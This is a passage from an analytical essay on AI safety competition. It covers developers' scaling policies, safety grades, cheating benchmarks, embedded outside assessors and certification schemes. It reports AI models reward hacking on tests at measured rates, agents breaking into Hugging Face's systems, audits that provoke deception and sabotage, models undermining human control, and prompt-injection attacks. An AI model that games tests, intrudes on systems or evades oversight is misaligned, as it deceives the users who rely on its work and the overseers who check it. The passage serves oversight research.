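The conditions would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. If its safeguards scored 80 out of 100 and a rival released an equally dangerous model with safeguards that scored 40, OpenAI could lower its own to 45 and still be more protective than the rival. The third condition would also be easier to meet than before, because a second poorly protected model adds less to the total risk when criminals can already use the first. If every careful developer has such a clause, the least careful developer can cause all of them to lower their standards.

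A conditional promise can also support restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms hold back because each knows the other would respond if it sped up. But this works only if a careless firm wants its rivals to keep holding back. A developer that has never invested much in safeguards may be happy to see its rivals relax theirs.

### What Anthropic dropped in 2026

Anthropic used to describe its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The company removed this language in the third version, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

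| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready in time | An implied promise to pause | No general promise to pause |
| Security against theft by governments | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Safeguards set out in advance | For the next two levels of capability | For the next level only |
| Public reporting | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | An overall risk report every three to six months, plus public safety goals |

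Anthropic's main reason was that one company can't control the total risk. If it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

It gave practical reasons too. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue strongly that they were safe, but the results didn't prove that they were dangerous. Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The research institute RAND had also concluded that the highest level of security against theft isn't currently possible. GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting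 it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

These are decent reasons, but they support much of the critics' case. If Anthropic's example had been enough to make rivals match its strictest promises, there would have been no collective problem to solve. The record so far suggests that developers copy safeguards they can manage and back away from those that might make them lose their competitive position. Anthropic says it could meet the 2025 standard without excessive burden, and it has kept those protections. It withdrew promises about more powerful models, which would have been far more burdensome to keep.

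The new policy also contains three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their level of safety, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay.

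The last is a direct promise to take part in a race to the top, and GovAI encourages other companies to copy it, but it covers only improvements that are easy to adopt. The second could require real sacrifice, but one careless rival can cancel it. If Anthropic had five such competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of meeting the condition, the chance that all five met it would be about a third.

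GovAI's researchers were unhappy about the change at first but later viewed it more favorably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. One expert who graded the company for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Both views could be right, because a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep could still have made it harder for other companies to promise less.

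According to the institute's reviewers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. They weren't necessarily following Anthropic, since OpenAI's clause about rivals came ten months before Anthropic's third version. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

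Still, a company's own policy can constrain it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that its Astra model had crossed the policy's "Critical" threshold for hacking, the first model to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards during development and before release. Astra was a valuable product, and OpenAI could have read the evidence more leniently. But it was under unusual pressure, because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was also rewriting the policy at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), whereas a builder in a Finnish safety contest can't change the inspector's form.

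### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is AI's closest equivalent to a safety contest. Seven outside experts grade companies in six areas, using public documents and a questionnaire. The fourth and newest edition covers evidence up to June 3, 2026.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
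| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies in both editions, one received a higher grade, four received lower grades and three stayed the same. The highest grade didn't change and the lowest fell, much as in Eastern Finland's construction contest in 2025.

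Letter grades can exaggerate small changes in the scores. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth, and xAI narrowly missed a D−. The institute also changed the test slightly by adding two indicators, for serious incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. For the first time since the index began, xAI didn't return the questionnaire, which may explain some of the fall in its score.

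The scores look better over a longer period. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower, with Meta failing, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have improved since then, but xAI and Z.ai, also graded in 2024, have not clearly done so. This is roughly what one would expect if only some companies were competing on safety, although the institute has changed its indicators since 2024, and new laws and summits could have had the same effect.

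The index mostly measures what companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor safety from one that says little, and that it has to assume official reports are true. The leaders do best where improvement is easiest. Anthropic gets a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for existential safety, meaning its plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed people. No company scored higher than that on existential safety, and six of the nine failed. A small team can publish a document about how a model should behave within a few months, but nobody yet knows how to control a superhuman model well enough to earn an A.

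Anthropic also had the best grade for its safety framework, a B−, even though reviewers criticised it for dropping its pause promise. A company can lower its standard and stay in first place if its rivals' standards are even lower.

### Cheating rates for models

Other scorers test the models directly. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which has 17 tests of how models behave when they act as agents. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

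An agent that had ten such chances to cheat a day would cheat about once every 12 days at Astra's rate and six times a day at Gemini 3.8 Flash's. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents meet these chances many times a day in ordinary work. It also warns that a model that cheats when little is at stake may also cheat when the stakes are higher.

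Two other organizations have measured cheating, using different tasks and mostly different models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports results from the British government's AI Security Institute.

| Developer | Frontier Hazard Tracker | CheatBench | AI Security Institute |
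|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.1% (Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) | 11% (Opus 5.5) | 9.1% (Opus 4.7) |
| OpenAI | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | at least 39% | 11.4% to 14.1% (GPT-5.4 to 5.6) |
| xAI | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% (Grok) | – |
| Google | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 75% (Gemini) | – |

OpenAI's CheatBench figure is an inference. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, the second most honest model in the test, cheated 39% of the time, so any OpenAI model tested cheated at least that often.

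Opus 5.5 cheated almost three times as often on CheatBench as on Gray Swan's test, so a buyer can learn little from a single percentage about how often the model will cheat at work. The scorers disagree about whether OpenAI or Anthropic does better, perhaps because OpenAI improved a lot with its newest model or because Gray Swan's scenarios happen to suit it. But the two scorers with results for Grok and Gemini both put them far behind Anthropic. These tests seem more useful for identifying bad models than for choosing between good ones, which helps if the aim is to raise minimum standards.

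Rankings also depend on which hazard is tested. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best in Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. Attackers succeeded against it 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. A company could therefore truthfully advertise that one of its models came first for safety even if its other models, or the same model on another test, did badly.

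Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But it sells security services to some of the developers it scores, including Anthropic and OpenAI (Gray Swan's *Latest News*), so it has a reason not to offend them. Nvidia helped to develop some of Gray Swan's newer tests and still scored poorly, which is mildly reassuring.

### Does anybody buy by the scores?

Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, hopes that the tracker will start a race to the top. That can happen only if a bad score harms the developer.

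Cheating is a promising first target for competition on safety because it hurts the customer. A company that pays for an agent to fix its software doesn't want one that makes the tests pass without fixing anything. Kolter says that businesses running an open model on their own computers want to know that it behaves reasonably by default. But a buyer can sometimes manage the problem without changing supplier. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can help. TechRadar notes that some of the models with poor results are widely used, perhaps because they are cheap or fast, though Gray Swan's scores are too new to have affected many purchases.

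The Future of Life Institute's grades are even harder for buyers to use when choosing a model. They rate the company, and many of the practices they cover protect people other than its customers. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) tells business readers, the grades don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. Unlike with crash-test ratings, I know of no sales data or survey showing that buyers choose models by either set of scores.

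A score can affect developers even if buyers ignore it, because recruits and journalists read the rankings and engineers like having a number to improve. But raising the score isn't always the same as improving safety, as carmakers showed when they strengthened only the side of the car that the tester hit. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. Buyers have much less reason to complain about that than about an agent that fakes its work.

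### Adler, Rinehart and the evidence

Steven Adler and Will Rinehart agree that customers punish some kinds of bad behaviour. But because this pressure doesn't reach every developer, Adler wants competition on safety to be combined with rules that raise the minimum standard.

Rinehart has more confidence in the market and in learning from mistakes. His main evidence is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations and tries to provoke deception, sabotage and other misbehaviour. A second model then scores the result. Over 2025, the misalignment scores of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI fell substantially, even though the models became more capable. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says his team finally has a score it can work to improve.

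This is real progress, but only partial evidence for Rinehart's explanation. Researchers at these companies might have reduced misalignment without commercial rivalry, because Petri made it easier to measure. Developers may also have trained their models to do well on this particular audit. Rinehart warns that nothing guarantees the trend will continue as models become more powerful.

He also calls xAI "a different story altogether". xAI sells to much the same customers as the other three, so the market apparently put too little pressure on it. It failed the Future of Life Institute's index and did badly on both cheating tests. I think Rinehart is largely right about the leading developers and Adler is right about the rest.

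How much the rest matter depends partly on how capable their models are. The institute kept DeepSeek in the index even though DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the companies were chosen. A low grade is less alarming for a developer in that position than for one at the frontier, at least until it catches up. The problem isn't confined to companies with poor overall grades, as Google's 62.8% shows.

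Anthropic has moved towards Adler's position. It still lists setting an example among its methods, but its 2026 policy says the best way to make the whole industry safe is probably for outside bodies to govern all the relevant frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough.

### Agreeing to be safe

Developers could also try to solve the problem by agreement. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed, within days of each other, the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on other companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify. David Krueger, one of the index's reviewers, welcomed these gestures but complained that the companies still aren't telling people how urgent the risk is (Future of Life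 Institute).

An agreed pause would avoid the main weakness of acting alone. In Gan's model, a common rule did far more good than one lab's restraint. But competitors who agree to produce less may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification, and for most others they weigh the benefits to competition against the harms.

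Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure and also one of the hardest to defend in court, because a judge could easily see it as a restriction on output. He gives the example of OpenAI's charter, which promises that if a careful rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting the rival would presumably require the rival's consent, which would make it an agreement.

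Sharing test methods or accident reports is much easier to defend, but uncertainty can still deter companies. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones already on sale, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason. The government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors might have helped, but the antitrust agencies withdrew them in December 2024.

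On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the renamed xAI), according to the Associated Press. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

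The lawsuit doesn't prove that the subscribers' argument is right. Companies often say similar things in public without having agreed on anything, and several leaders may support a slowdown because they saw the same dangerous models. But if courts accepted the argument, promising to slow down if others do would be legally riskier than promising to slow down regardless. Developers have been moving from unconditional promises to conditional ones.

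Antitrust law poses much less risk to a company that copies a rival's better safeguard on its own initiative, so it doesn't obstruct the ordinary race to the top. It mainly affects expensive measures that no developer wants to take alone. Felstead suggests that Congress amend an existing law on joint research, which gives collaborators some protection but excludes agreements to restrict output. Companies could then agree to a pause after a specific danger sign, for a limited time and subject to review. Such a narrow exception would make it harder for them to use safety as an excuse to keep prices up or newcomers out.

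## Who assesses and certifies AI developers

Public scorers such as Gray Swan can mostly test only released models. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside assessors would also work inside their companies, where they can study unreleased models and question staff. These assessors investigate particular questions and publish reports, but don't issue certificates.

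Independent assessment of AI developers quickly gained support after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to bring in assessors who could publish their main findings without the company's editorial control. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" the same day. Later that month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for independent evaluation but doesn't explain how that evaluation should work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Each developer therefore negotiates its own terms with each assessor.

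Two people familiar with those talks told Reuters that, as of October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a team from METR, the nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had begun working inside the company. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

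Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove information that falls into narrow categories set in advance. METR can publicly object to those cuts without revealing the information removed. METR accepts no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations, though developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a report carried by KSL).

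According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners answer to a government, and a bank cannot choose or remove them.

Anthropic's other assessors have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand those rights after the review.

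### How tough METR has been

METR has criticised Anthropic several times. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The report relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and too crudely worded to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

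METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was more serious. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also said that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated how much the company's progress was speeding up. These findings were awkward for a company preparing to go public, so they are good evidence that METR will say things its host dislikes.

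Outsiders can't easily check METR's reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had cut most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable and will probably apply to much of the evidence about the most dangerous models. He added that this assessment began well before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it.

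METR depends on developers' invitations, though not on their fees, so it faces much the same temptation to be lenient as a garage that wants a driver to come back next year. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first offered them two days on site. They eventually got six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings, but said that while drafting and cutting the report they had kept in mind that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting assessors after the next accident (Reuters).

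### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on November 16. Their tasks at OpenAI are much narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the employees it can talk to |
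| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's team of six will stay at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unflattering (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say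 so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant extra access, and sees the report before publication so it can request cuts. Transluce can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the uncut version, so somebody with authority over the company will see the findings about internal models that the public won't.

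Goodfire looks least like an independent assessor. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi compares its role to contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but it mostly helps the company when the finding is that the company broke its own rules.

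None of this amounts to the access Altman promised, and Transluce says its own pilot falls short of it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the internal messages in which employees discuss their work, and that only two of the four seem able to interview staff (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. A bigger gap, as thezvi points out, is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policy.

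Anthropic's example evidently had some influence, since Altman presented his promise as following Anthropic's. But the attack on Hugging Face and the White House accord were also pushing OpenAI in the same direction. OpenAI matched the announcement within a day, but the access it had granted two months later was much weaker.

The developers that did worst on the Future of Life Institute's index are mostly missing from these arrangements. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an earlier METR pilot in February and March 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

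### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors learn a lot from employees, so it matters whether employees feel safe talking to them. Shortly before OpenAI announced its four assessors, it fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak says that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026)). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that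 he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

OpenAI says the dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation found the researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also told the *Wall Street Journal* that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

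Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the details. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. That has only partly happened, since METR returned in November with a narrow task. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't know what is safe to tell an assessor. The simplest remedy would be a written rule on what staff may share, with protection for anyone who follows it.

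### What AI certificates cover

A certificate needs a standard, and no good standard exists for the worst dangers. Existing certificates cover easier questions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that discussion of auditing and verification is ahead of the science, because there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certifier checks that the organisation has a policy, assesses the risks of its systems, assigns clear responsibilities and audits itself. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had been certified. The standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and doesn't require the certifier to test one. The developer chooses and pays the certifier and decides which products to include. The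 workplace safety standard OHSAS 18001 worked in much the same way, but its good results on workplace injuries may not carry over to harm to people outside the organisation.

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025. Auditors review a company's safeguards, and testers repeatedly try to make its agent leak data, invent facts or do something harmful. A company that passes can get insurance against some of the agent's failures. The insurer has a financial reason to want a strict test, as do the car insurers that fund IIHS.

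The insurer's incentive weakens for very large disasters. If a policy pays out at most $50 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether the agent does $50 million of damage or $50 billion. In addition, AIUC-1 certifies agents that businesses sell or use, so it provides little evidence about how a frontier developer guards an unreleased model.

The EU's AI Act requires an assessment before a company sells AI for high-risk purposes such as hiring, although these duties don't apply yet. In most such areas the company will assess its own system. Outside certifiers will mainly assess some biometric systems and products that already needed outside certification, such as medical devices.

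The most capable general-purpose models need no certificate under the Act, but their developers must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers should also get independent evaluations, with some exceptions, but they pick the evaluator. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it. Like the auditors in the Gujarat trial, those experts would not be hired by the company they assess. But the Commission doesn't have to inspect every model, so they might never assess a given developer's models.

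### Private regulators that compete

Some people want assessors to compete under government supervision. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would write detailed rules, monitor their clients and compete to find cheaper and better methods. Hadfield and Clark think this system would bring in expertise that governments lack and adapt faster than legislation.

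Licensed regulators might compete for clients by being lenient. To deter this, the proposal would have the government audit the regulators and revoke the licence of any whose clients fell short of the required standard. A lenient regulator would then risk its whole business, and a developer couldn't avoid scrutiny by staying out of the scheme.

This could work well for harms that a government can count, such as chatbots that give dangerous medical advice. It would work less well for rare disasters, because there is too little exposure to judge the risk from results. If a lenient regulator oversees two developers and lets each run a 1% risk of catastrophe every year, there is an 82% chance that nothing happens in ten years. The government would probably see a perfect record and renew the regulator's licence. To avoid this, it would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which requires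 the expertise that the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled such a market and warned governments against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because developers adjust to how closely their regulator watches them.

Paying regulators a bounty for each violation they catch can reward lax regulators more than strict ones. For example, a strict regulator whose ten clients all follow the rules catches nobody, while a lax one whose ten clients all cut corners might catch three. With a bounty of 1 per catch, the strict regulator earns nothing and the lax one earns 3. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the payment when the government finds that they missed a violation. If the default payment is 1 per client and the government discovers four of the lax regulator's seven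 misses, the strict regulator earns 10 and the lax one earns 6. The scheme depends on the government finding those misses, so the government needs its own inspectors.

American state legislators have considered voluntary schemes in which state-approved private bodies, now often called independent verification organisations, certify AI developers. The best-known example is California's SB 813, introduced in 2025. The original bill would have had the attorney general approve these bodies and given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by their models. It had not become law by the end of 2025.

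To prevent leniency, SB 813 would have required the certifying bodies to show they were independent of the industry and to report every year. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval if a body lost its independence, if its methods became outdated or if a model it had certified caused serious harm.

The most contentious part is the reward, which is protection from lawsuits. Developers need a reason to seek a voluntary certificate, and this protection would attract them without costing the state anything. But people injured by a model might lose their compensation because a certifier made a mistake. The developers with the most to fear from a lawsuit would also have a strong reason to look for an easy certifier. Making certifiers share the liability for models they approve would reduce that temptation, though it might leave few organisations willing to do the job.

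### A FINRA for AI?

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) avoids certifier shopping because American brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to it. It is a private body, funded by the industry, that writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, inspects them and fines them. It can also expel a firm, which puts the firm out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

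FINRA resembles INPO, the nuclear industry's inspectorate, but it has more legal power and publishes its disciplinary actions. Unlike the voluntary schemes, it can hold the worst firms to a minimum standard as well as the best. Compulsory membership of a similar body for AI would bring in developers such as xAI that have had little to do with outside assessors, at least if they wanted to sell in the United States.

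A single supervisor can still be careless. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board concluded that its examiners had missed chances to uncover Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud, despite receiving warnings. A stockbroking supervisor can also learn from thousands of firms and a steady flow of complaints. In AI, a few companies would pay most of the fees and employ many of the experts, and they might write rules that suited themselves and kept newcomers out.

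An AI version would also need a capable government agency to oversee it. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body shouldn't have the final word on who may do business. No American agency yet oversees frontier AI the way the SEC oversees stockbrokers.
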